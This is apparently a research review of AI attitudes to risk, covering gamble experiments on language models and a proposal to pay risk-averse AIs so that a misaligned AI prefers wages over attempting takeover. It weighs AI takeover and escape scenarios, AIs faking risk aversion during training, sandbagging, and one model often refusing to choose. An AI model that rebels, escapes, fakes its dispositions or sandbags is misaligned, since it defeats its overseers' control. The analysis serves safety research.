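Without a cap, an AI that controlled its own reward could take extreme risks. Yass imagines one that stores its reward as a number in memory, so each extra bit doubles the largest reward it can record. Its utility is linear in reward, so that utility grows exponentially with memory. The AI would risk everything it had for a 1 in 80 billion chance of gaining 37 bits, because those bits would multiply its maximum reward by 2³⁷, or about 137 billion.

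Yass also suggests that trainers might increase rewards as improvements become harder to find, to keep a program from settling for easy gains. That could make its utility curve more convex. But in the discussion under the post, Yass came to doubt that trainers would raise rewards this steeply, because a program might learn to delay finding a solution in order to earn more for it.

An AI trained on reward may end up pursuing something else. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares specifying a reward to writing an employment contract that can't cover every situation. Even if the AI is an optimizer, we can't be sure what it is optimizing. An AI that pursues reward and one that pursues paperclips might earn the same reward throughout training, but respond very differently to a chance to take over the world. Researchers can offer current models gambles to measure their attitudes to risk, or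 train them to be cautious, but either way they must extrapolate to far larger stakes.

### What natural selection favors

Natural selection also shapes attitudes to risk, and its effect depends on whether individuals share the same luck. In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha (2011) compares two types of animal. The safe type always finds enough food for five offspring. The risky type finds enough for either one or nine, with equal probability, so it also averages five.

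If each risky animal's luck is independent, a large population of them averages close to five offspring each, so neither type has an advantage. But suppose their luck depends on the weather, so that all the risky animals have nine offspring in good years and one in bad years. Over ten generations with five good years, each safe animal has 5¹⁰ descendants, or about 9.8 million, and each risky one has 9⁵, or 59,049. The safe type ends up outnumbering the risky type by about 165 to 1.

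The risky type still averages 9.8 million descendants across all possible weather. Much of that average comes from the one chance in 1,024 of ten good years in a row, which would produce about 3.5 billion descendants. Okasha explains that selection depends on each type's share of the population, and a type that does very badly in some years loses more of its share than it regains in good ones.

Arthur Robson described the general result in 1996. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) explains that selection favors the highest expected number of offspring when risks are independent. When everyone shares the same risk, selection favors the highest expected logarithm of that number, much as the Kelly rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. In the paperclip formula, f turns food into offspring, and V is linear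 for independent risks and logarithmic for shared ones. The logarithm adds f′/f to the animal's aversion to risk in food, on top of any aversion due to diminishing returns from extra food.

Okasha thinks this resembles theories such as Buchak's more than expected utility. The biologist John McNamara showed that the type that selection favors also has the highest weighted average number of offspring, with weights that differ from the true probabilities. Years that are bad for the population get extra weight, because each offspring then makes up a larger share of the next generation. In a population consisting only of the risky type, a bad year counts nine times as much as an equally likely good one. With those weights, the safe type averages 5 offspring and the risky type 1.8.

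These results depend on what counts as the safe alternative. Robatto and Szentes, in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, found that selection can be neutral even toward shared risks when they affect the continuous rates of birth and death. Robson and Samuelson explain that this is consistent with the earlier result. Multiplying by nine and by one in alternate years gives the same long-run growth as multiplying by three every year. The risky type would therefore do as well as a safe type with three offspring, which matches the risky type's average growth rate but is below its average of five offspring. Sudden disasters are an exception in Robatto and Szentes's model, and selection favors less tolerance of them.

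Competition can also favor risk-taking. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) examines the long-standing conjecture that contests such as patent races select for risk-takers. The simulations in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* produced riskier preferences when more types competed in a finite population. *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hopkins, 2012) builds on a finding that people about to compete for status may accept fair gambles even if they are risk-averse in both wealth and status. Like the paperclip maker at war, these competitors may need to get ahead of a rival for their resources to be worth much.

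### An agent with no rivals

These evolutionary results apply to populations in which some types replace others, so an AI that already controls everything faces no selection pressure. It could recreate the conditions for selection by sending out copies of itself that varied and expanded independently. It could prevent that variation by checking every copy against the original.

Selection might still affect which AI gets that far. Commenters on Yass's post argued that we are unlikely to meet a powerful convex agent, because it would keep gambling until it lost everything. The argument is good for an agent that faces one bet after another. But one commenter added that an agent stops gambling against others once it owns everything, and a convex agent might aim for that. It would then face only the risks it chose to take in its own projects, such as dangerous experiments.

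A single contest among many AIs could even favor bold ones. Suppose 100 bold AIs each make one independent attempt to take over the world, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and any number of cautious AIs never try. About 95 attempts will fail, but there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will succeed. The AI in control would then be a bold one, and with no rivals left, nothing would select against its boldness until one of its gambles went wrong.

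## Experiments on the gambles language models choose

Researchers can offer gambles to language models, the kind of program behind today's AI assistants, but not yet to a superintelligence. A language model learns to predict text from a vast number of examples, and further training shapes how it answers questions. Its choices between gambles can be more or less coherent, whether they are cautious, neutral or bold. In almost all of these experiments, the model has nothing real to win or lose.

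### Three pairs of gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, presented three pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 people. The last column of the table below shows what an agent with square-root utility and no other money would choose.

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs | Risk-neutral choice | Square-root choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 | A | B |
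| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 | B | B |

Ge and colleagues also turned the gains into losses, swapped the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation, and sometimes replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This produced 324 questions, and each model answered each question ten times. The researchers then compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff.

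The leading models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the risk-neutral agent. Conversational models, which usually answer straight away, had correlations below 0.5. People had a correlation of only 0.14, probably because the gambles resemble ones on which people are known to depart from expected value. In this experiment, the more risk-neutral models were also more consistent. The reasoning models gave nearly the same answers when the options changed places, while the conversational models often changed theirs.

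To find out what separates the groups, Ge and colleagues compared different versions of the same models. When the question stated the odds, the conversational version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B chose almost at random between losses. The version trained for mathematics chose so regularly that a formula with four adjustable numbers predicted its answers almost perfectly. A larger Qwen model and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 showed the same contrast. In Olmo 3, the difference was already present after the first stage of the reasoning version's training, in which the model imitates worked examples, and later stages changed little. The conversational version started as a copy of the reasoning version at that point, and its choices became less regular with further training, which suggests that training can remove this regularity as well as produce it.

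This is good evidence that training matters, but the reasoning versions also write out their work, so the difference may simply come from having a chance to do the multiplication. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the risk-neutral agent, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back.

Three small gambles also reveal little about the shape of a utility curve. An agent whose utility is a power of its winnings makes all three risk-neutral choices if the power is between about 0.73 and 1.24. With $100,000 in savings, the square-root agent would make them too, and so would a logarithmic agent, which refuses to bet everything it has at any odds. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted gave a power of 0.85 for the mathematical Qwen and 1.33 for the reasoning Olmo, although the two models made nearly the same choices.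 For people, one version of the formula gave 0.87 and another gave 0.04, which would mean extreme caution.

The experiment does provide evidence against one kind of caution. An agent with linear utility and Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² would choose option B in all three pairs, regardless of its wealth.

### How coherent the choices are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Utility Engineering* that larger models have more coherent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Circular preferences were rarer in larger models, and in the largest they appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes.

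Mazeika and colleagues used these choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, then asked models about lotteries over the outcomes. The larger the model, the closer its utility for a lottery came to the average utility of the prizes, weighted by probability. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because it derives utilities from choices between gambles, whereas these utilities came from choices between certain outcomes. The trend also held when models had to estimate the odds themselves, as with an election.

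More coherent models did not necessarily have straight utility curves. When the outcomes were quantities, such as numbers of lives, a logarithmic curve often fitted well. If a model applied this curve to gambles, a coin toss between 1 unit and 100 units would have the same expected utility as 10 units for certain, although the toss averages 50.5 units. The curve came from choices without risk, so it measures the model's attitude to gambles only indirectly.

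In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested coherence and risk attitude together. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
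| Chooses one of the listed options | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Has no sudden jumps in preference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Has no circular preferences | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Treats two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The low scores in the fifth row mostly reflect a preference for options in a particular position. This preference is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can also decide choices between different portfolios that are about equally good. In the seven models with downloadable weights, position alone determined 42% of those choices and none of the choices in which one portfolio was plainly better.

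All 12 models were risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster described each with the utility curve x − βx², where x is the percentage return, and β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. A portfolio with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% has the same utility as a certain return of about 7% at the low end of that range, and as a certain loss of about 1.4% at the high end.

These estimates depend heavily on wording. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their sentences with a compact table, β for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.009 to 0.00015, which is close to risk neutrality. Letting four of the models reason first made two less cautious and two more cautious. The curve can't describe large gains, because at the highest β it turns downward above a return of about 44%, which would mean that gaining more money is worse than gaining less.

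Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, found a plainer inconsistency. They asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, using two settings for how random the answers were. All but two or three models named a finite sum, with a median of $10 at one setting and $20 at the other. These sums look like ordinary human caution.

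Huang and colleagues then ended the game after 20 tosses, with a prize of $2²⁰ if heads had not come up. The expected value of this version is exactly $21, and nearly all the models bid that amount. But the full game never pays less than the shortened one, and sometimes pays more. By these counts, at least 11 models bid more for the shortened game than for the full one at the setting where the median bid for the full game was $10. A model that acted on those bids would pay to exchange a ticket to the full game for a ticket to the shortened one.

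The models' caution disappeared in another version too. Huang and colleagues told them they had $10,000 and could play the full game 100 times, at the same price each time. At one setting, 15 of the 28 models bid $100 a game, which commits all the money. A player who did this would lose over half of it more than 90% of the time.

None of these experiments directly tests the independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster's last test has a similar name in economics, but it concerns adding an option to a menu, not mixing gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) does test reasoning models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence.

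Randomness in a model's choices makes independence hard to test. Suppose a model chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair divides both chances by four, so independence requires a model that prefers the $3,000 option in the first pair to prefer it in the second too. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that an expected utility maximizer whose choices are noisy can appear to violate independence.

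For example, suppose the agent takes the sure $3,000 95% of the time. The difference in expected utility is a quarter as large in the second choice, so under a standard model of noise the agent picks the $3,000 gamble 68% of the time. It would switch from the $3,000 option to the $4,000 one in about 31% of trials, and switch the other way in only 3%. A researcher could mistake this for a preference like the one Allais described. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so tests on them need to rule out noise as the explanation.

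### The newest models

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested more recent models. In one experiment, 15 OpenAI models chose between a sure number of game tokens, from 5 to 15, and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. Among the full-sized models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers, a risk-neutral model that takes 10 tokens over the gamble but prefers the gamble to 9 gets an estimate of about 9.5. GPT-5.6 was therefore effectively risk neutral.

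Earlier small models were erratic. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly risk-seeking at 10.02, and GPT-5.4 nano was risk-averse at 7.06. By GPT-5.6, models of every size were within half a token of risk neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues also gave four leading models dozens of versions of the question that differed only in unimportant ways. Some rephrased the odds, while others added a sentence, such as a notice that a financial adviser would review the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed their choices. The certainty equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. (Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but their figures measure variation, so its higher numbers mean that it was the least stable.)

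Opus 5 was also more cautious than the others, and more sensitive to what a choice was about. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was more cautious still and often refused to choose. GPT-5.6 Sol treated realistic scenarios as arithmetic problems, and its choices depended little on what the payoff was or whether an option was illegal. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that making models larger doesn't inevitably make them risk neutral. That seems right, although Opus 5 isn't a clear example of a model that is both coherent and cautious, since it was less consistent than its rivals.

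### Whether stated preferences affect behavior

A model may choose consistently on a questionnaire without acting on those choices elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first worked out how each model ranked outcomes such as policies or lives saved in different countries. The rankings were coherent enough to predict about 94% of the choices set aside for checking.

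The models then did writing tasks framed as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

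The models could have written better entries, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when the instructions simply urged them to try hard. The promised outcome also affected what they wrote, because entries written to fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

This result makes it less likely that a model's answers about gambles predict what it would do. The preferences could still affect its behavior, because a model that doesn't write better essays to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly could still steer toward them when it has a real choice.

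### Why coherence and risk neutrality came together

The axioms don't require risk neutrality in money or tokens, so the models' coherence and risk neutrality more likely both come from a habit of calculating expected payoffs. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable because they are more likely to do this calculation. An agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected payoff is coherent. It would be just as coherent if it averaged the square roots of the payoffs, but worked examples in mathematics more often average the payoffs themselves.

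The evidence on training fits this explanation. In Ge and colleagues' paired models, mathematical training produced both consistency and risk neutrality. Buchanan and Foster trained the same small model toward either near risk neutrality or caution, and it had few or no circular preferences either way. The St. Petersburg results also fit, because most models bid the expected value when it was finite and easy to calculate, but bid something like a typical human answer when it was infinite.

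A training experiment could test whether models become risk-neutral because they become coherent or because they learn risk neutrality from examples. Researchers would start with a model that chooses cautiously but not very consistently, and train it further in mathematics and programming, leaving out every example that calculates an expected payoff. The model's choices should become more consistent under either explanation, but its caution should fade only if coherence makes models risk-neutral.

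The questions would have to measure independence and attitude to risk separately. For instance, the model could choose between forty galaxies for certain and a coin toss for a hundred, then choose again after both options had been mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. Comparing its two answers would test independence, while the option it prefers would show its attitude to risk. Some prizes should have no number attached, like the puppies and frogs Carlsmith used to explain the theorem, so that the model couldn't simply multiply each prize by its probability. Researchers would also need to repeat the questions and find the point at which the model was indifferent, so that they didn't mistake noise for a violation of independence.

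Even a well-designed test with hypothetical dollars would be weak evidence about how a model would gamble with a civilization. Small bets are a poor guide to an agent's utility curve, as Rabin's theorem illustrates. A cautious agent may also sensibly give risk-neutral answers if it expects many such questions. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and they acknowledge that the dangerous cases may involve tiny chances of extreme outcomes.

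*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates how risky a model judges a situation to be from how it acts on that judgment. In a real decision, a model would have to estimate the odds itself, so it might gamble with a civilization either because it was willing to accept the danger or because it had underestimated it. Bets with stated probabilities can measure only the model's willingness to accept danger.

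The results would matter more if models also calculated expected payoffs when making much larger decisions. The arithmetic is the same for worlds as for tokens, so a model that treated worlds as GPT-5.6 Sol treats the payoffs in these scenarios would accept Cowen's bet at 51%.

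## A 2026 proposal to train AIs to be averse to risk

Developers may be able to choose a model's attitude to risk instead of accepting whatever it picks up from its training examples. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published in June 2026, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. They see this as a second line of defense in case an AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend.

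A misaligned AI may have little to lose by rebelling, since developers would modify it or shut it down if it openly pursued its own goals. Thornley and MacAskill propose that developers pay the AI for its work and let it spend the money on almost anything it likes. If it rebelled, it would forfeit all future pay. If the AI were cautious enough, it would prefer even a small wage to a risky attempt to take over the world.

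The target is a CARA curve, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future pay. Real AIs could only approximate it. (The risk-averse training that *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys has a different aim, which is to make a model's worst answers less harmful.)

### Why $394 can beat the universe

Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it resources worth W dollars, and failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, people promise to pay it x dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep the promise. With α = 0.01 per dollar, its expected utilities are

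rebelling: 0.50 × (1 − e^(−0.01W))

cooperating: 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).

The first is always below 0.50, however large W is. The AI will therefore cooperate if the second is at least 0.50, which requires e^(−0.01x) to be no more than 1/51. Solving for x gives

x = 100 × ln 51 ≈ $393.18,

which Thornley and MacAskill round up to $394. That sum already gives the AI a utility of 0.98, so the rest of the universe could add only another 0.02. One extra percentage point of probability is worth more.

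In general, if the AI expects payment with probability q and a successful rebellion with probability p, the offer must be at least

x = (1/α) × ln[q/(q − p)].

A risk-neutral AI would instead demand a share p/q of everything it could win. Throughout the table, the chance of a successful rebellion is 50%.

| Chance that people pay | Offer to the CARA AI | Offer to a risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
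| 50.1% | $622 | 99.8% of the universe |
| 51% | $393 | 98% |
| 60% | $179 | 83% |
| 75% | $110 | 67% |
| 100% | $69 | 50% |

So the risk-neutral AI wants more than half the universe even if it fully trusts the promise. It would have little reason to trust a promise that large, and an AI that received half the universe would be well placed to seize the rest.

The $394 is a present value, equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money at 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times more, in case developers have misjudged the AI's caution or its trust in them, and because an AI that matters morally may deserve better pay. They would also pay every running copy separately, since a copy might not care what the others earn.

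Unlike a square-root agent, an AI with this curve wouldn't become bolder as its savings grew.

### How cautious to make it

The formula divides by α, so an AI with α = 0.000001, which is almost risk-neutral in small bets, would need 10,000 times as much, or about $3.93 million. That wage of roughly $1,000 a day might still be a bargain for a superintelligence's work. Developers can therefore aim for a wide range of acceptable values of α.

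Too much caution causes a different problem. Suppose the AI could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01 it cooperates, because the theft has an expected utility of only 0.09. If α were above about 0.07, it would steal.

A risk-averse AI could still take risks in its work. Hedge fund traders are usually risk-averse with their own money, but bonuses can lead them to take risks with the fund's. Paying the AI could also discourage sandbagging (deliberately doing a task badly). Suppose solving some safety problem would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe as payment for solving it, while the AI with α = 0.01 would do it for $1.99.

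### When the AI expects to win

The formula has no solution if the AI thinks it is at least as likely to win as to be paid. An AI that puts its chance of victory at 99% would accept $529 if it were 99.5% sure of payment, but it would refuse any sum if it were only 98% sure, because rebellion would then be the safer choice. Making the AI more cautious wouldn't help, because α affects the price but not whether a deal is possible.

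Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first, including earlier versions of the same AI partway through training. Those AIs might suspect that an apparent chance to take over was a test, and could accept payment for revealing their real goals or for helping to align their successors. The scheme could affect what a superintelligence is like, but it offers little protection against a misaligned one that is already sure it could take over.

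### Would the AI keep this attitude?

Even an AI that learned the intended attitude to risk might later abandon it on reflection. Thornley and MacAskill admit that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise, but they argue that a reflective AI would have no reason to give up this preference.

They first argue that a CARA agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on it. This is an advantage over Buchak's rule, which gives a sophisticated agent a reason to bind or rewrite itself.

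Their second point is that if a CARA agent would refuse independent gambles one at a time, it also refuses them in bulk. Agents with constant relative risk aversion, such as those with square-root or logarithmic curves, often accept the bulk offer. How they feel about staking a given share of their wealth doesn't depend on how wealthy they are.

This second comparison is good evidence about how the agents behave but poor evidence about their stability. A square-root agent that accepts 10,000 gambles after refusing one maximizes the same utility function throughout, so it has no more reason to rewrite itself than a CARA agent does. Developers might still prefer CARA because its caution doesn't fade as choices accumulate.

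CARA also has weaknesses that Thornley and MacAskill don't discuss. Wilkinson's argument about infinitely many correlated agents would reverse the choice of a CARA agent that cared about what happened everywhere. CARA's utility curve also has an upper limit but no lower one. If the agent's losses could be arbitrarily large, a St. Petersburg game that charged money instead of paying it would have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the agent would have Lin's problem in reverse. An AI that can't fall below zero wealth avoids this, but one that cares about paperclips or suffering may not.

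Even complete immunity from exploitation wouldn't show that the AI would keep its attitude to risk, because it might have other reasons to change. Anna, Boris and Clara are all immune, and they have three different attitudes.

A better argument is that the AI would use its present curve to judge any replacement. A risk-neutral successor would give up the likely $394 for the gamble on the universe, which the present AI considers a worse choice. So the AI has a reason to avoid becoming risk-neutral, as long as its present curve describes what it really wants.

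### If the AI thinks its caution is a mistake

Someone who is afraid of flying might consistently choose to travel by train and still want to be rid of the fear. An AI could view its caution the same way. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible and noticed that training had made it refuse good bets, it might try to remove the caution.

Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training an AI to be risk-averse in dollars would change its goal. If an AI values every paperclip equally, knows that each dollar buys the same number, and chooses whatever serves its goal best, it must be risk-neutral in dollars. Making it risk-averse therefore has to change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality, and false beliefs or irrationality would hurt its performance on other tasks.

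That is plausible, but training might instead produce a narrow habit. An AI could learn to choose cautiously whenever it sees a list of gambles, and stay rational and well informed everywhere else. The habit would not hurt its performance in training, so training would not tend to remove it, but a later AI that reflected on its habits might drop it.

Wei Dai, whose argument about war and red paperclips came up earlier, raised the related problem that an AI that is good at philosophy should be uncertain about what is valuable. This is hard to reconcile with training it to have one fixed set of values. Thornley replied that the difficulty affects every attempt to train an AI's values. He added that almost all human moral philosophers are risk-averse in resources, and that their caution acts as an outside check on their theories. AIs might learn to treat caution the same way.

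The arithmetic makes Dai's worry more serious. Suppose the AI is 99% confident in its CARA curve and gives 1% to a linear one, scaled so that both agree on the value of the first dollar. If it averages the two and still sees a 51% chance of payment against a 50% chance of victory, people must again offer it about 98% of the universe, because the linear part grows with the prize while the CARA part can never contribute more than 1. An AI that followed only the curve it found most credible would still accept the $394. Both ways of handling the uncertainty satisfy the axioms, so coherence doesn't determine which one the AI would use.

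### Takeover as a form of insurance

A cautious AI might also want power to make the world more predictable. If it spends its wages on paperclips, its actions will slightly change whom people meet and which children they have, and these changes will unpredictably affect how many paperclips the world eventually makes. Taking over would greatly reduce this uncertainty.

Thornley and MacAskill show that this uncertainty hardly raises the price. Suppose victory is worth 1,000 paperclips. Without the uncertainty, the AI must be paid enough to buy 392.95 paperclips. Adding any amount of random variation to every outcome except victory never raises that figure above 393.18. The increase is so small because a failed rebellion would expose the AI to the same variation without any wages, and rebellion fails slightly more often (50% of the time) than cooperation goes unpaid (49%).

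They give a similar answer to the worry that a cautious AI would seize power to prevent a disaster, such as the 2,000 red paperclips in the earlier example. Wages would only partly offset the disaster, but the AI is slightly more likely to receive them than to succeed in a rebellion. Given a 20% chance of disaster, the AI has a 10% chance of facing it in full if it rebels and a 9.8% chance if it cooperates, so it cooperates.

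But this assumes that the disaster doesn't affect whether people pay. If the same war or collapse that produced the red paperclips also halved the chance of payment, cooperating would leave a 14.9% chance of the full disaster, and the AI would rebel whatever its wage. Thornley and MacAskill recognize that payment in bad times matters when they discuss instructions that raise the risk of catastrophe. An AI that is 90% sure of receiving and spending its wages during a catastrophe will tolerate about a tenfold increase in that risk, but it would need to be 99.9% sure to tolerate a thousandfold increase. They therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal such as maximizing welfare without constraints.

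### Threats

Because the curve has no lower limit, an AI that can't be tempted by a huge prize may still give in to a huge threat. Dai imagined a foreign adversary that threatens to fill space with red paperclips and then start a nuclear war unless the AI secretly helps it. An extra 0.001% chance of 2,000 red paperclips would lower the AI's expected utility by about 4,850 units, while no wage can raise it by more than 1. The adversary therefore needs very little credibility, as long as it seems less likely to carry out the threat if the AI obeys.

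Thornley replied that the AI's developers have the advantage over an outsider, because they can watch the AI more closely and the message might be one of their own tests. The advantage depends on how closely each side's response is tied to what the AI does. Dai objected that developers couldn't reduce the harm after a nuclear war, so their response would make no difference.

Thornley's best answer was for developers to promise extra pay to any AI that reports a threat. If the AI could spend that pay on blue paperclips before the adversary acted, doing so would remove most of the harm, as in the earlier example. The promise would help much less if the money arrived too late to spend. Thornley also suggested that developers could make small counter-threats, but was unsure whether developers would find this ethically acceptable.

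Dai also raised an objection that doesn't involve an adversary. Once an AI has savings, it has more to lose if they are taken away than to gain from its next payment, and its own developers could take them away through error or a change of policy. If there is a 1% chance of this each year, the AI has only a 37% chance of keeping its savings for a century, so it might prefer an escape plan with an 80% chance of success.

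Thornley answered that a CARA AI is always mainly interested in its next $400. At $10 a day it would earn that in 40 days, and it would be foolish to risk that money by trying to escape. This seems right if the AI can quickly spend its wages on something nobody can take back, but it is less convincing if large savings sit for years in an account the developers control.

### Would caution only delay a takeover?

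The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that people might be better off with AIs that take risks. A bold AI might attempt a takeover with little chance of success, and the failure would be a clear warning. A cautious one might do nothing, or accept deals until it was strong enough to win. He also doubted that a badly misaligned AI trained to be cautious would stay cautious when it had a real opportunity to take over.

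Thornley replied that even a risk-neutral AI wouldn't try unless it had a real chance of success, perhaps above 1%, and that such a chance is a lot to risk for a warning. People might also dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction. A cautious AI could provide evidence about its goals on demand. Anyone could give it money, tell it to donate the money to a charity, and promise not to punish it for disobeying. If it had other goals, it would spend the money on those instead.

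Greenblatt still thought a failed takeover would persuade more people. He also worried that companies would keep retraining their models until none accepted deals, which might select for AIs with more dangerous motives. But he said we should probably prefer risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones if we could choose, perhaps keeping some risk-neutral ones for experiments. That conclusion is reasonable, because a warning has value only if people act on it, and a risk-neutral AI's takeover attempt might succeed.

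Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, thought the proposal could be a good backup if misalignment seemed likely, the AIs had less than about an 80% chance of taking over, and a pause was impossible. He would still put more effort into giving AIs good goals. He also worried that paying AIs would only get work as good as people can measure. This is a problem for alignment research, where a bad plan may look like a good one.

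Thornley agreed that good goals should come first, with risk aversion as a failsafe. For work that is hard to judge, he would pay the AI an ordinary wage whether or not people adopted its plan, and add a bonus once people could tell whether the plan was good. Waiting five years would raise the $394 to about $633 at a 10% discount rate. The bonus gives the AI a reason to do honest work only if it expects people to survive, to become able to judge the work, and to keep their word.

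Mallen also suspected that AIs would fake risk aversion during training. Thornley replied that risk aversion may be quick to learn, so an AI might acquire it before it can deceive anyone. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites an experiment in which GPT-4o began making risk-averse choices after one pass through 32 examples. This supports the claim about speed, but further training might remove the risk aversion just as quickly.

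### Training on small gambles

The most direct method would be to offer an AI real gambles, reward it for choosing as a CARA agent would, and let it spend what it wins. Thornley and MacAskill also describe a way to combine this with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, the AI starts with no money and developers pay it so that a total reward of G brings it

w = −(1/α) × ln(1 − βG)

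dollars, where β is a small number that sets the scale. Then u(w) = βG, so whatever raises the expected reward also raises expected CARA utility. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first point of reward brings $10.54 and the ninth brings $69.31, because the AI needs more money to get the same utility as it grows richer. But an AI that cared only about reward, and not at all about dollars, would behave in exactly the same way. This training therefore can't tell us which of the two it has produced.

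Either way, developers can afford to train only on small gambles, but the proposal depends on how the AI treats the largest possible one. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with hypothetical money in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it a choice between a likely, modest payment and a less likely prize up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than any in training.

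| Method | How it works | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with some questions where the best options are exactly equal | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | The model learns to favor the cautious answer in pairs of answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal activity as it answers | 39% |

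Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. The improvement is large but, as they acknowledge, not enough for a failsafe. An AI that chose safely 70% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of passing up all of ten independent opportunities to rebel.

### Training a cautious character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of a description of the character they wanted a model to have, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and the CARA formula with α = 0.01. One copy of the model, which never saw the description, answered everyday questions about uncertain decisions. A second copy, with the description in its instructions, calculated how likely it would have been to write each word of those answers. Training then moved the first copy's probabilities toward the second's. None of the training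 questions offered a choice between gambles with stated odds.

The table shows how often each model made the safe choice, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The trained figures are for the best of the 12 descriptions, and the last column is for the best of three methods from Zhang and colleagues, which train models directly on gambles.

| Model | Untrained | Character training | Description in the instructions | Training on gambles |
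|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.6% |

All four models could play the character when given the description, but only Google's two Gemma models learned it well through training. Choosing the best of 12 descriptions also gives character training an advantage, since each of the other methods had only one run.

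The results changed when Dhoot and colleagues altered the format, for example by hiding the gamble inside a longer task or replacing the odds with words such as "likely". The two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the versions trained on gambles. One possible reason is that the original test included an instruction to think briefly and return only a label, while these tests didn't. When asked to divide a budget, the Qwen models typically wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answered.

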